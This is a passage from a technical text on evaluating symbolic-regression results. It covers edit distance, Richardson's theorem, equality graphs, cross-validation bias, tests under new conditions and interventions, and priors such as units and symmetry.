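### Partial credit for a nearly correct formula

A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a formula with one wrong operation from one that is wrong throughout. Matsubara and colleagues propose an edit distance instead. They simplify both formulas, replace every constant with the same symbol, and count the steps needed to turn one expression tree into the other, where each step inserts, deletes or renames a node. They divide this count by the number of nodes in the planted tree and cap the result at 1. Changing (x + y) × z into (x + y) + z takes one step, and the planted tree has five nodes, so the distance is 0.2.

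Equations separated by a short distance can still behave differently. Turning sin x into cos x takes one step, while turning it into x − x³/6 takes six. By this measure cos x is the better answer for the pendulum, although it gives the largest force at the resting position, where the true force is zero. The scale is also too coarse for short equations. The equation 3 sin x has two more nodes than sin x, which has only two, so the distance is already at its maximum of 1.

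To find out whether people agree with the measure, Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 scientists, engineers and doctoral students to rate how close various formulas were to the planted ones. The ratings had a correlation of −0.416 with the edit distance and 0.005 with R². The edit distance accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ratings, and R² for practically none. This is evidence that edit distance reflects how similar two equations look to an expert. The ratings do not show whether a formula at a shorter distance is more useful to a scientist.

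*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for equation recovery, also reports the Jaccard index. This is the number of distinct parts that two formulas share, divided by the number of distinct parts in the two formulas combined. The formulas (x + y) × z and (x + y) + z share four parts: x, y, z and x + y. Each also has one part that the other lacks, which is the whole formula, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67.

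### What Richardson's theorem rules out

Algebraic checks sometimes fail to recognise that two formulas are equal, and no improvement can eliminate all such failures. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that, for a broad class of expressions, no procedure can always decide whether an expression is zero everywhere. The class contains every expression built from a variable, the rational numbers, π and log 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Two formulas f and g are equal exactly when f − g is zero everywhere, so no procedure can always decide whether two formulas in the class are equal.

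A later version of the proof turns questions about whole numbers into questions about such expressions. It uses the fact that sin πx is zero only when x is a whole number. Given any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, a mathematician can use sin πx to build a function h that falls below 1 somewhere exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. The expression |h − 1| − (h − 1) is then zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution.

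Despite the theorem, a checker can decide most of the cases it meets. It can always decide whether two polynomials, or two ratios of polynomials, are the same by multiplying out and comparing coefficients. The theorem's proof relies on the absolute value. Many equation searches leave this off their list of operations, but a search that allows squares and square roots can rebuild it, because √(x²) = |x|. In practice, a checker usually misses a match because it reaches a time limit or lacks a simplification rule.

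Proving two formulas different is easier than proving them equal, because one point where their values clearly differ is enough, while agreement at a thousand points still leaves some doubt. Kahlmeyer and colleagues use this to put limits on the true recovery rate under the SRBench rule. Their algebraic check counts a formula as recovered only if SymPy can prove the match, so it gives a lower limit. For an upper limit, they compare the formulas at 1,000 random points, with every variable between −100 and 100, and look for a constant difference or ratio. That range easily separates the pendulum pair, since the cubic is about −167,000 at x = 100.

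They found no difference between the two limits, and now use only the numerical check because it is much faster. They also tested both checks on the Feynman equations. They had SymPy rewrite each equation to get an equal partner, and replaced one variable x with x + 1 to get an unequal one. Both checks were right every time. The numerical check took 0.03 seconds and the algebraic one took 2.55 seconds.

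This was an easy test, because SymPy had produced the equal pairs itself and a shift of 1 changes the values almost everywhere. The numerical check can miss a difference confined to a small region. Suppose the planted equation is xyz and a program returns xyz + exp(−x² − y² − z²). The extra term is practically zero more than 6 units from the origin, and a sphere of that radius fills only about 0.01% of the test region. In about nine tests out of ten, none of the 1,000 points would fall inside the sphere, so the check would accept the wrong formula.

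### Equality graphs

A simplifier usually keeps only the latest version of a formula, so an unhelpful early step can hide a match. An equality graph keeps all the versions. *EGG-SR* builds these graphs into several kinds of equation search. Its example, from Jiang, Wang and Xue (2026), in *EGG-SR*, starts from log(x₁³x₂²) and the rule that log(ab) equals log a + log b:

1. The program stores the formula as a tree and puts each part, such as x₁³, in a class of its own.
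2. It looks for parts that match the left side of the rule. The whole formula does, with a = x₁³ and b = x₂².
3. It adds the right side, log(x₁³) + log(x₂²), and reuses the copies of x₁³ and x₂² that it has already stored.
4. It merges the class of the new sum with the class of the original logarithm, which records that they are equal.
5. It repeats this with all its rules until they produce nothing new or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

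The program can then extract the simplest version or a random sample of versions. To compare two formulas, it can put both in one graph and check whether they end up in the same class. A search can also store the formulas it generates in the graph. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) explains that a quick lookup then shows whether the graph already contains a formula or any of its equivalents.

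Whether a program treats two formulas as the same depends on its rewriting rules. A rule that replaces sin²a + cos²a with 1 cannot by itself turn sin²x into 1 − cos²x, because neither formula contains that sum. The program would need a rule that replaces sin²a with 1 − cos²a. Some common rules hold only for certain values. For example, a/a equals 1 except where a is zero, so a program that applies this rule everywhere will treat some formulas as the same even though they differ at a point.

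Equality graphs often simplify equations better than SymPy does. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which equality graphs removed almost all redundant constants from formulas, while SymPy sometimes increased the number of constants.

Searches waste a lot of computation on equivalent formulas. In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) listed every formula with one variable and up to ten nodes that their set of operations allowed. They found 80,407 distinct formulas and about 50 times as many expression trees. When they ran an evolutionary search on measurements of pipe flow and of galaxies, 80 to 90% of the formulas it evaluated were equivalent to ones it had already tried. Even their list of the best formulas contained duplicates that differed only in the signs of fitted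 constants, because they had stopped building the graph early or lacked a rule needed to match them.

The penalty discussed earlier that is based on the number of candidates should count only distinct formulas, since copies add no new chances of a lucky fit. The description-length penalty is computed for one particular tree, so for a formula with 50 equivalent trees it is too large by log 50, or 3.9 nats.

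Jiang and colleagues use the graphs to avoid some of the wasted effort. In a search that builds formulas one step at a time, a result from one branch also updates the equivalent branches. In reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to propose formulas that score well, the program combines the rewards of equivalent proposals, which makes the training signal less noisy. For searches that use a language model, the program adds equivalent versions of earlier formulas to the prompt. Jiang and colleagues prove that the first two changes make the search more efficient under certain assumptions, and they report more accurate formulas within the same time limit. These changes help a search find high-scoring formulas sooner, but they do not help it choose between the true equation and a false one that fits just as well.

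### Rankings that depend on the criterion

Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five equation searches with their default settings on 1,000 secret formulas, and added linear regression, which can only return a weighted sum of the variables. Here the edit distance is the average number of steps, so lower is better:

| Method | Recovery rate | Jaccard index | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
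| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

PySR ranks first by every criterion, but the other methods rank very differently depending on the criterion. gplearn has the second-highest recovery rate but the worst edit distance. Linear regression recovers none of the equations but comes second on edit distance, because its formulas are short and a long wrong formula takes many edits to correct.

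PySR's average Jaccard index of 0.49 includes the formulas that PySR recovered. If those all scored 1, the wrong ones averaged only about 0.28, little better than linear regression. The wrong formulas would then share fewer of their parts with the planted ones than the "about half" that Kahlmeyer and colleagues infer from the index.

The choice of measure can also change which method ranks first. On the 30 easiest problems in SRSD-Feynman, the test set that Matsubara and colleagues built, uDSR reached an R² above 0.999 every time, while PySR did so on 20. But PySR recovered more equations under the SRBench rule, 18 against 15, and had a better average edit distance, 0.27 against 0.48.

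Another version of the problems included variables that had no effect on the result. On the 30 easiest problems, DSR reached the R² threshold on 23 but recovered only 3 equations, while PySR reached it on 6 and recovered all 6. About 45% of the DSR formulas that passed the threshold across the easy, medium and hard problems contained at least one of the irrelevant variables, so a scientist who relied on R² would have concluded that those variables mattered.

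In their 2025 proposal for a new SRBench, Aldeia and colleagues plot each formula's R² on held-out data against its size instead of using a recovery rate. For problems with an accepted equation, they also mark the formula closest to that equation. They simplify the formulas only a little before measuring their size, because they consider SymPy unreliable for this.

A formula can be close to the data on such a plot and still have the wrong form. For Kepler's third law, in which a planet's period is proportional to the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun, the closest formula was 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, with an R² of 1.00. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at large distances, whereas the true period keeps growing. The data set has only six rows, so holding out a quarter of them leaves one or two planets for the test. Aldeia and colleagues comment on form separately, reporting that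 only one program retrieved any of the first-principles equations. It retrieved Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the period and brightness of certain stars.

### Extrapolation error as a substitute

Garmaev and colleagues argue against relying on symbolic criteria at all. They point out that algebraic simplification is unreliable, and that many different formulas can fit the data equally well while being hard to compare. They prefer to measure the error outside the range of the training data, where a formula that only approximates the correct one usually fails. They fitted formulas to 128 points with every variable between −2 and 2, and tested them at 8,192 points where every variable was between 2 and 4 or between −4 and −2.

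The strongest argument for judging equations by their error on new data is that this error is easy to compute, whereas simplification can fail to show that a correct answer matches the true equation. Scientists can also use this error on real measurements, where the true equation is unknown. The argument that several different formulas can fit equally well is weaker, because that is a reason to compare their forms more carefully.

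Their own results include formulas that pass the extrapolation test without being quite right. In one, the program returned the planted logarithm plus an extra term of 0.00001|x|, and its average extrapolation error on that problem was below 10⁻¹⁰. In another, the planted equation was

(2.84x² + 1.84x − 2.33)/(−0.66x² + 2.94x + 1.35)

and the returned formula contained an extra 0.00017x. The average extrapolation error was about 10⁻⁶. But the planted equation levels off near −4.3 for large x, while the extra term keeps growing, so at x = 10,000 the returned formula gives about −2.6. SRBench's threshold of 10⁻⁴ would remove the extra term from the first formula but not from the second. Garmaev and colleagues acknowledge that such terms can survive, and they describe low extrapolation error as indirect evidence that the form is correct.

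To use this test, the experimenter must also decide how small an error counts as a recovery. If they fit the pendulum between −0.5 and 0.5 and then double the range, as Garmaev and colleagues did, the cubic's mean squared error on the new angles is about 0.000012. That is plainly too large for the true equation if the data are exact, but it would be hard to notice with the original noise, whose variance is 0.0001.

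The direction of the extrapolation also matters. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x, which are nearly indistinguishable for large x if the data contain even slight noise. At x = 100 the logarithm adds less than 0.05%, and its share keeps shrinking as x grows. To detect it, the experimenter would have to test near zero, where log x goes to minus infinity and x² approaches zero.

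## What tests on unseen data catch and miss

Extrapolation is one of several ways to test an equation on data not used in the search. The false equations a test can expose depend on how far its readings depart from those used in the search. The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What is new | False equations it tends to expose | False equations that tend to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
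| Random split | Only the noise | Close fits to noise, such as the degree-19 polynomial | Many single useless terms; the cubic for the pendulum |
| Repeated splits (cross-validation) | Only the noise, averaged over many splits | More of the useless terms | The cubic, and still some useless terms |
| New starting conditions | The path that the system takes | Equations that hold only on the recorded path, such as the transport equation for a single wave | Approximations that are good wherever both paths go |
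| New range | The values of the variables | Local approximations, such as the cubic | Formulas whose error shrinks in the chosen direction |
| Deliberate intervention | How the variables depend on one another | Formulas that rely on a bystander, such as a barometer reading used to predict storms | Different mechanisms that respond alike |

A forecaster can predict storms from a barometer in any season and at any pressure, but the predictions fail if someone moves the needle by hand.

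The order is only a rule of thumb, because a stronger test can miss errors that a weaker one catches. Holding the pendulum still at 0.3 radians shows that the formula that calculates the force from the speed is wrong. The cubic still passes, because it differs from the sine by only 0.00002 at that angle.

### Why cross-validation keeps useless terms

In a random split, the program fits its formulas to, say, 80% of the readings, and the user compares the formulas' errors on the other 20%. This easily rules out the degree-19 polynomial, but it cannot distinguish between the pendulum's two equations. With 20 readings held out, the cubic has the lower error on them 49% of the time. The test is weaker still if all the readings come from one recording of a moving system, because almost every held-out reading then lies between two that the program has fitted.

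Useless terms also pass surprisingly often. Suppose that the program fits the coefficient b of a useless term to n₁ readings, and the user tests the result on n₂ others. Adding the term changes the sum of squared errors on the held-out readings by

b² Σ xᵢ² − 2b Σ xᵢeᵢ

The first part is the damage done by a wrong coefficient. The second part depends on the new noise and is as likely to help as to hurt. In a large sample, the luck outweighs the damage with probability

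(1/π) arctan(2√(n₁/n₂))

With an 80/20 split, a useless term has a 0.42 chance of lowering the error on the test data, so the test rejects it only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Collecting more data does not help if the split stays the same. If the search has already picked the best of 100 useless terms, the term's fitted coefficient is larger than usual, which makes the harm to predictions easier to detect, but the term still passes about a quarter of the time.

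Cross-validation repeats the split and averages the errors, so the luck of any one split matters less. Over many random splits, the same algebra gives a simple rule. If Z²/2 is the gain in log-likelihood that the term brings on all n readings, the term gets in when

Z² > 1 + n/n₁

| Share of readings used for fitting | Threshold for Z² | Chance of accepting one useless term | Average number accepted out of 100 | Readings for an even chance of keeping a true term a tenth the size of the noise |
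|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but one | 2 | 0.157 | 16 | 200 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 0.134 | 13 | 225 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.083 | 8 | 300 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 1,100 |

The first row describes leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the formula on one reading at a time. Its figures are the same as AIC's, and Shao (1993) notes in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* that the two methods are equivalent in large samples. He showed that the probability of leave-one-out choosing the best model does not approach one as the number of readings grows, because it keeps choosing models that are too large. The remedy is to hold out a share of the readings that approaches 100% as the data grow, while the number used for fitting also keeps growing. Shao called this a "somewhat shocking discovery" because it is the opposite of leaving out a single reading.

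The remedy works because a program that fits a useless coefficient to only a few readings gets it badly wrong, and the error shows up on the many readings held out. However, weak true terms also fail the test, as the last column shows. The remedy also needs plenty of data. It would not work for Kepler's third law with a data set of six planets, because 10% of that is less than one planet.

Yang (2008), in *Consistency of Cross Validation*, describes the problem as a failure to distinguish two correct models. The equation with a useless term counts as correct because setting that term's coefficient to zero makes it true, so its predictions approach the true ones with more data. Yang shows that far less extreme splits can be enough when comparing flexible curve-fitting methods that approach the truth more slowly. Ordinary cross-validation will also reject a straight line for the pendulum once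 there are enough readings, because the line's extra error does not shrink.

Leave-one-out can even be the better choice if every candidate is false. *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) sorts the common criteria by their behaviour in large samples. Those that resemble BIC work when the list of candidates contains a correct model of fixed size, and those that resemble AIC, such as leave-one-out, work when it does not. A user who wants the true equation is assuming the first case, while one who wants a good approximation may prefer to assume the second.

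### When the held-out data become a target

These calculations assume that the user looks at the held-out scores once. If a search keeps adjusting its formulas to improve those scores, Goodhart's law applies to them as well.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 two-class data sets of 64 points each and trained a classifier on every set. Ordinary training did not determine three of the classifier's settings, so an optimiser adjusted them step by step to lower the cross-validation error. On average, that error kept falling, but the true error, which they could calculate because they had generated the data, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

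People often recommend leave-one-out cross-validation because it gives an almost unbiased estimate of a model's error. Cawley and Talbot argue that when the estimate is used to choose a model, its variance matters at least as much as its bias, because picking the lowest estimate tends to select a model whose error was underestimated by chance. Their experiment involved only three adjustable settings, whereas an equation search may compare many thousands of forms.

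Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a more extreme example in *The reusable holdout*. An analyst had 10,000 training readings, 10,000 held-out readings and 10,000 variables, all unrelated to the yes-or-no outcome. The analyst kept the variables that had more than a chance-level correlation with the outcome, in the same direction, in both sets. About 5% of the variables, or some 500, pass by luck. On average, each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the outcome in the held-out set, but a classifier that adds up their votes is right 63% of the time on that set and 50% of the time on fresh data.

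Their solution puts a gatekeeper between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the gatekeeper compares its training score with its held-out score. If the two roughly agree, the gatekeeper returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The analyst can submit a huge number of models this way, as long as few of them turn out to overfit.

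Held-out data no longer provide an independent test if an equation search scores every candidate on them, or if a researcher changes the list of operations and reruns the search until the held-out score improves. Cawley and Talbot recommend repeating the entire selection inside each split, so that the readings used for the final score don't influence any choice. A simpler alternative is to keep a second held-out set and use it once. Both methods still test the equation only under the conditions of the original readings.

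### New starting conditions

An experimenter can start a system that changes over time from a different state and check whether the equation predicts what follows. *SysBio-SR* (Rao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this test on a large scale and also checked whether the equations contained the right reactions.

Rao and colleagues collected 198 published models from biology, with one to five variables each and 661 equations in all. In 95 of the models, every reaction follows the law of mass action. Another 66 contain Michaelis–Menten terms, such as x/(K + x), which level off as x grows, or Hill terms, such as xⁿ/(Kⁿ + xⁿ), which act more like a switch. The other 37 contain more complicated rate laws. For each model, they simulated 512 readings from the usual starting state and gave them to 11 search methods. They then simulated another 512 readings from a different starting state, with the same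 equations and constants, and compared these new readings with each method's predictions.

For 161 of the models they also scored the reactions. A term counts as correct if it has the right variable increasing or decreasing and the right type of rate law; the fitted constants do not matter. Precision is the share of the returned terms that are correct, and recall is the share of the true terms that the method found. Reaction F1 combines them:

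F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two scores can diverge, as they did for a small model of the cell cycle, x′ = a − bx⁹/(K⁸ + x⁸), which has constant production and a switch-like loss. One method returned the form c + dx − ex², in which only the constant term is correct. That is one of the three returned terms, so precision is 1/3, and one of the two true terms, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. Yet the returned equation's R² from the new starting state was 0.993. The two equations would give different predictions at high concentrations, where the true loss grows in proportion to x and the returned one in proportion to x².

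In the table's averages, simulations that failed or had a negative R² count as zero, which partly explains the low scores. Only three methods return reactions that Rao and colleagues could match.

| Method | R² from the original start | R² from the new start | Reaction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KineSelect | 0.770 | 0.508 | 0.447 |
| SISR | 0.661 | 0.426 | 0.391 |
| FFX | 0.658 | 0.367 | – |
| SINDy-PI | 0.391 | 0.310 | – |
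| PySR | 0.342 | 0.233 | – |
| LLM-SR | 0.313 | 0.222 | – |
| Reactive SINDy | 0.166 | 0.142 | 0.292 |
| ODEFormer | 0.215 | 0.136 | – |
| FE-AFP | 0.123 | 0.094 | – |
| EPLEX (better of two versions) | 0.086 | 0.050 | – |
| SINDy | 0.038 | 0.033 | – |

Testing from new starting states exposed some false equations but missed many others. FFX and SISR scored about the same on the original trajectories, and SISR was clearly better on the new ones. But on Munz2009, a published model of a zombie outbreak, KineSelect and SISR both had an R² of 1.00 from the new start, even though KineSelect's reaction F1 was 0.92 and SISR's was 0.43. KineSelect reached an R² of at least 0.90 from the new start on 65 of the 161 models, and its F1 was below 0.5 on 18 of those 65. SISR reached that R² on 56 models, and its F1 was below 0.5 on 17 of them.

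Rao and colleagues built both KineSelect and the benchmark. Like SISR, which came from another group, KineSelect evolves whole sets of reactions. It also chooses a rate law for each reaction from a list that includes Michaelis–Menten and Hill terms. Finally, it picks the set with the best product of two scores, one for fidelity to the data and one for simplicity. Compared with SISR, it raised the average R² for new starting states by 19.2% and the average F1 by 14.3%.

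Some of that advantage comes from the choice of test models, because SISR cannot express Michaelis–Menten or Hill terms and 66 of the 161 scored models contain them. But KineSelect also did better on the models with only mass-action reactions, with an F1 of 0.560 against 0.507, and it hardly ever got the Michaelis–Menten or Hill terms right (F1 of 0.059 and 0.025). Noise at 5% of each variable's variation removed the advantage in finding reactions, with an average F1 over three runs of 0.354 for KineSelect and 0.362 for SISR.

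One alternative to KineSelect's final selection rule is to keep the candidates whose simulated error is within 5% of the lowest and take the simplest. This gave an average R² of 0.598 from new starting states and an F1 of 0.323, compared with 0.508 and 0.447 for KineSelect's own rule. A developer who chose between the rules by accuracy from new starting states would therefore have picked the one that finds fewer of the true reactions.

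A low F1 score can result from limited data as well as from a poor search. Each method was given only one trajectory per model, and several mechanisms may fit that trajectory equally well. A high F1 does not guarantee the right mechanism, because the score is based on comparing terms in equations. Under these matching rules, the two mechanisms for splitting molecule A, which give identical equations, would score 0.86 against each other.

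### A new range

A system started from a new state may stay within the range of the training data, so a stricter test uses values outside that range. In experiments by Garmaev and colleagues, formulas fitted to data between −2 and 2 often failed badly just outside that range. SINDy approximated a planted logarithm with an average squared error of 1.1 inside the range and about 1,700 outside. PySR's formulas for a ratio of two quadratics had an average error of 0.00005 inside and 2.1 outside, so a random split of the data inside the range would have missed the large errors.

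A test outside the range of the data can be easier to pass than one inside it. For the planted equation (0.53 − 2.94x)/(2.32x + 1.80), PySR's average error was 0.00004 inside the range and about 2 × 10⁻¹² outside. The equation goes to infinity at x = −0.78, inside the range, and near that point a tiny error in a constant causes a large error in the prediction. Far from that point, the same error has little effect. An equation can also pass at one distance and fail at the next, as the Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets did when it passed for Uranus and failed for Neptune.

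### Equations that stay the same across experiments

Testing on new starting states or a new range will not expose the barometer formula, because the barometer and the weather keep moving together. To expose it, someone has to disturb one of them. *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems* (Pfister, Bauer and Peters, 2018) introduces CausalKinetiX, a method that builds this idea into the search by looking for an equation that holds in several experiments carried out under different conditions.

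The method concentrates on one target variable Y, such as the concentration of a protein, and assumes that its rate of change depends on certain other variables in the same way in every experiment. For each candidate equation it takes these steps:

1. It draws a smooth curve through the readings of Y in one experiment, without using the candidate. This is fit A.
2. It fits the candidate's constants to all the other experiments and uses the result to predict the slope of Y in the first one.
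3. It draws a second curve through the same readings, this time forcing the slopes to match the predictions. This is fit B.
4. It calculates how much worse fit B is than fit A, and repeats the procedure for the other experiments.

With n recordings in total, and RSS the mean squared distance between a curve and the readings, the score is

T = (1/n) Σ (RSS_B − RSS_A) / RSS_A

A low T means the equation fits well and constants fitted to some experiments also work in the others. If one experiment disturbs the barometer, a formula that relies on the barometer reading predicts the wrong slopes in that experiment, and its T rises. Pfister and colleagues prove that, with enough recordings and fine enough time steps, every equation that stays the same across the experiments ranks above every one that does not.

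This guarantee holds only if no experiment changes the way Y itself responds and the experiments differ enough to disturb every bystander. A user can rarely check either condition. If no experiment disturbs the barometer, the barometer formula is as stable as the true one.

In 500 simulations of reactions between heated sugar and milk protein, CausalKinetiX found all the direct causes of the target without a single false one more than half the time. Pfister and colleagues also tried it on real measurements of a metabolic network, with 411 candidate substances and five experimental conditions. A conventional least-squares method with ten terms fitted the data better, with an average error of 0.83 against 0.96. When they left out one condition at a time, refitted the constants and predicted the missing condition, the order reversed:

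| Method | Average error on the conditions used for fitting | Average error on the condition left out |
|---|---|---|
| CausalKinetiX | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Least squares, 10 terms | 0.83 | 2.95 |
| Least squares, 3 terms | Not reported | 3.45 |

The short least-squares model also failed, so having fewer terms does not explain CausalKinetiX's success. But the test data were not entirely unseen, because all the methods had chosen their equations using all five conditions, including the one being tested. Only the constants were estimated from the other four alone. This favours CausalKinetiX in particular, because its score already rewards equations that predict each condition from the others. It had also chosen its equation from up to 161,700 combinations of three terms using only five conditions, which is the kind of data reuse that Cawley and Talbot warn about. Nobody knows the true equation for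 this network, so the experiment cannot show whether the selected substances are the real causes.

### Forecasts under new interventions

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program whose stated goal is to predict the results of new experiments. A language model proposes equations, a statistical routine weighs them against the data, and the program chooses the next experiment where the leading candidates disagree most. Murphy scores the program on its predictions for experiments it has not performed. He does not score whether it recovered the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can give similar predictions even under intervention.

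One of his tests consists of 57 simulated enzyme reactions, in which the program can set seven inputs, including concentrations, temperature and acidity. An equation passes if its typical error on a logarithmic scale is below 0.05. Three of his examples show what such a pass means:

| True law | Equation returned | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis–Menten | The same form | 0.002 | Pass |
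| Michaelis–Menten with an inhibitor and an effect of temperature | The true law multiplied by three factors that do not belong | 0.033 | Pass |
| A simple power of the concentration | A Hill term, which levels off | 0.115 | Fail |

The test caught the equation that levels off when it should keep growing. It missed the three extra factors because, after fitting, they barely changed the predictions. A competing program that relies on PySR passed the third problem with an error of 0.018. It found a power law but also included small powers of the five inputs that have no effect. A chemist who read either of the passing equations with extra factors as a description of the mechanism would wrongly conclude that the enzyme responds to inputs that do not affect it. Murphy acknowledges that a finite set of held-out tests does not establish what causes what.

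### Why prediction counts for more than accommodation

In all these tests, the equation comes before the new data. A scientist who already has both sets of data can instead find an equation that fits them all, which philosophers call accommodation. The equation and the total evidence may be the same in both cases, so why should the order matter?

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor forms a theory from the first half of the data and correctly predicts the second half. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing a theory that fits it. Annie may have overfitted the data. If Penny had overfitted the first half, she would probably have failed to predict the second, so her success is evidence that she did not overfit.

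The example with 100 useless terms shows roughly how strong this evidence is. Suppose Penny uses half of the readings to pick the best term and add it to her equation. In a typical case, the enlarged equation beats the original on the other half only about 9% of the time. If the term belonged and had the coefficient she estimated, the enlarged equation would win about 91% of the time. A successful prediction therefore multiplies the odds that the term is real by about 10. Annie's good fit is much weaker evidence to an outsider, because a search through 100 terms will find one that improves the fit whether or not any of them belongs.

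On this account, the order of events matters only because outsiders usually don't know how carefully a scientist guarded against overfitting. If Annie is known to have used a suitable penalty for complexity, her theory can be the better one, since she estimated its constants from twice as many readings. Hitchcock and Sober therefore defend only a limited preference for prediction.

An equation search program can record every formula it tried, so a user can apply the right penalty for the number tried instead of relying on prediction alone. A single successful prediction is weak evidence if a thousand programs each made a prediction, because if equations with a useless term succeed 9% of the time, about 90 of the programs would succeed even if all their equations had one. The test data must also be new to the searcher. A language model whose training text included the held-out readings may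 be fitting them rather than predicting them, even if nobody put them in the prompt.

### When a false equation is good enough

For scientists who only want forecasts, an equation that keeps predicting well is good enough, whether or not it is true. Ecologists argued about a strong version of this view in 2013. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara, in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, simulated animal populations with chaotic dynamics and added noise, and fitted the equations that had produced the data. They found that methods that use no such equations, and predict from similar stretches of the past, forecast better than the fitted equations.

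Florian Hartig and Carsten Dormann replied in *Does model-free forecasting really outperform the true model?* that the problem was how the true model had been fitted. The standard statistical method gives biased constants when the dynamics are chaotic, and a simple change to it removed the bias and reversed the result. Equation searches can likewise discard a correct form because they fitted its constants badly. Perretti and colleagues answered in *The true model myth* that nobody has the true model of a real population.

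Hartig and Dormann have the stronger argument about the simulations, since the true equations forecast better once someone fitted them properly. But their reply does not show that the true equation always forecasts best. The calculation with an omitted term showed that it sometimes does not when readings are few or noisy. Perretti and colleagues also make a fair practical point, that a forecaster who has only the standard fitting method and doesn't know it is biased will do better without the true equation.

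Murphy's program produced a more recent example of useful false equations. It learned to predict the blood sugar of 30 simulated diabetes patients after meals and insulin doses it had not tried. The simulator tracks 13 hidden quantities, and Murphy allowed the program's models at most six, so every model it produced was false. After six experiments per patient, the models still predicted better than the alternatives he tested, which included sparse polynomial equations and direct forecasts by a language model. Each model applied to one patient, and the new meals and doses came from the same set of options as the old ones. A doctor could use such a model to choose among those options, but not to learn how a new drug would affect a quantity the model leaves out.

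## Assumptions about structure

Held-out data can only test formulas that a search has already found. With a structural prior, or assumption about form, the user rules out some formulas or marks them as unlikely before the program receives any data. This can decide between two formulas that agree at every recorded point when only one of them obeys a known law. However, a false assumption can rule out the true equation.

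### Units, symmetries and conserved quantities

Suppose a search is looking for the time T that a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, given its length L, its mass m, the strength of gravity g and the largest angle x₀. T is in seconds, L in metres, m in kilograms and g in metres per second squared. Only the mass contains kilograms, so nothing can cancel them and the mass drops out. The combination √(L/g) is in seconds, so every consistent formula has the form

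T = C(x₀) √(L/g)

and the search only has to find the function C of one variable. Units cannot help with C, because angles have none. For the same reason, sin x and x − x³/6 are equally acceptable as formulas for the force. The rule also weakens if fitted constants may carry units. If x is a length, x + x³ is inconsistent, but x + bx³ is fine when b is in units of one over an area.

Symmetry can distinguish the pendulum's two equations, the sine and the cubic. If the pendulum hangs from a rigid rod, a full turn brings it back to the same place, so the force must repeat every 2π. Only constant polynomials do that, so the assumption rules out the cubic without any readings near the top of the swing. It still allows equations other than the sine, such as sin x + 0.001 sin 2x, which also repeats every 2π.

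AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, looks for such properties in the data. It first trains a neural network to imitate the measurements, which lets it estimate values at points that nobody measured. If adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ never changes the network's output, the formula depends only on x₁ − x₂. A cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients, while one in their difference has four. The program also tests for separability, for example whether f(x, y) is a product g(x)h(y). Every such product satisfies

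f(x₁, y₁) f(x₂, y₂) = f(x₁, y₂) f(x₂, y₁)

A program can test whether a formula f(m, v) is a product g(m)h(v) by checking whether f(m₁, v₁)f(m₂, v₂) equals f(m₁, v₂)f(m₂, v₁). For the kinetic energy mv²/2, with masses 1 and 3 and speeds 2 and 4, the two sides are 2 × 24 and 8 × 6, which both equal 48. The formula m + v² fails because the sides are 95 and 119. When the test succeeds, the program can look for g and h separately. With 1,000 candidates for each, it has 2,000 formulas to try instead of a million.

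A conservation law restricts how quantities can depend on one another. For a frictionless pendulum with angle x and angular speed ω, the user can require that ½ω² + V(x) stay constant for some function V and every starting state. Differentiating with respect to time gives ω(dω/dt + dV/dx) = 0, so the acceleration can depend only on the angle. The requirement rules out the earlier formula that calculated the force from the speed, but it allows both the sine and the cubic, which conserve slightly different energies.

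Prior probabilities make some formulas harder to select without ruling any out. The Bayesian machine scientist derives its prior from published equations, so formulas built from rarely used operations get a lower prior probability. Suppose that including the sine of an exponential makes a formula 10,000 times less probable than its rival under this prior. To be selected, the formula must then exceed its rival's log-likelihood by log 10,000, or about 9.2. If each reading adds 0.01 to the difference on average, that takes about 920 readings. The prior also reflects which operations researchers have tended to use in published work, and these may suit mechanics better than ecology.

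### Choosing among formulas for Kepler's third law

A much stronger assumption is that the true equation follows from theory that scientists already accept. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, combine an equation search with a theorem prover. One of their examples is Kepler's third law for two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ that circle their common centre of mass. The theory consists of a few rules, or axioms:

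- The distances from the centre of mass satisfy m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ and add up to d.
- The gravitational force is Gm₁m₂/d².
- The centrifugal force on the second body is m₂d₂w², where w is the rate of rotation.
- The two forces are equal, and the period is p = 2π/w.

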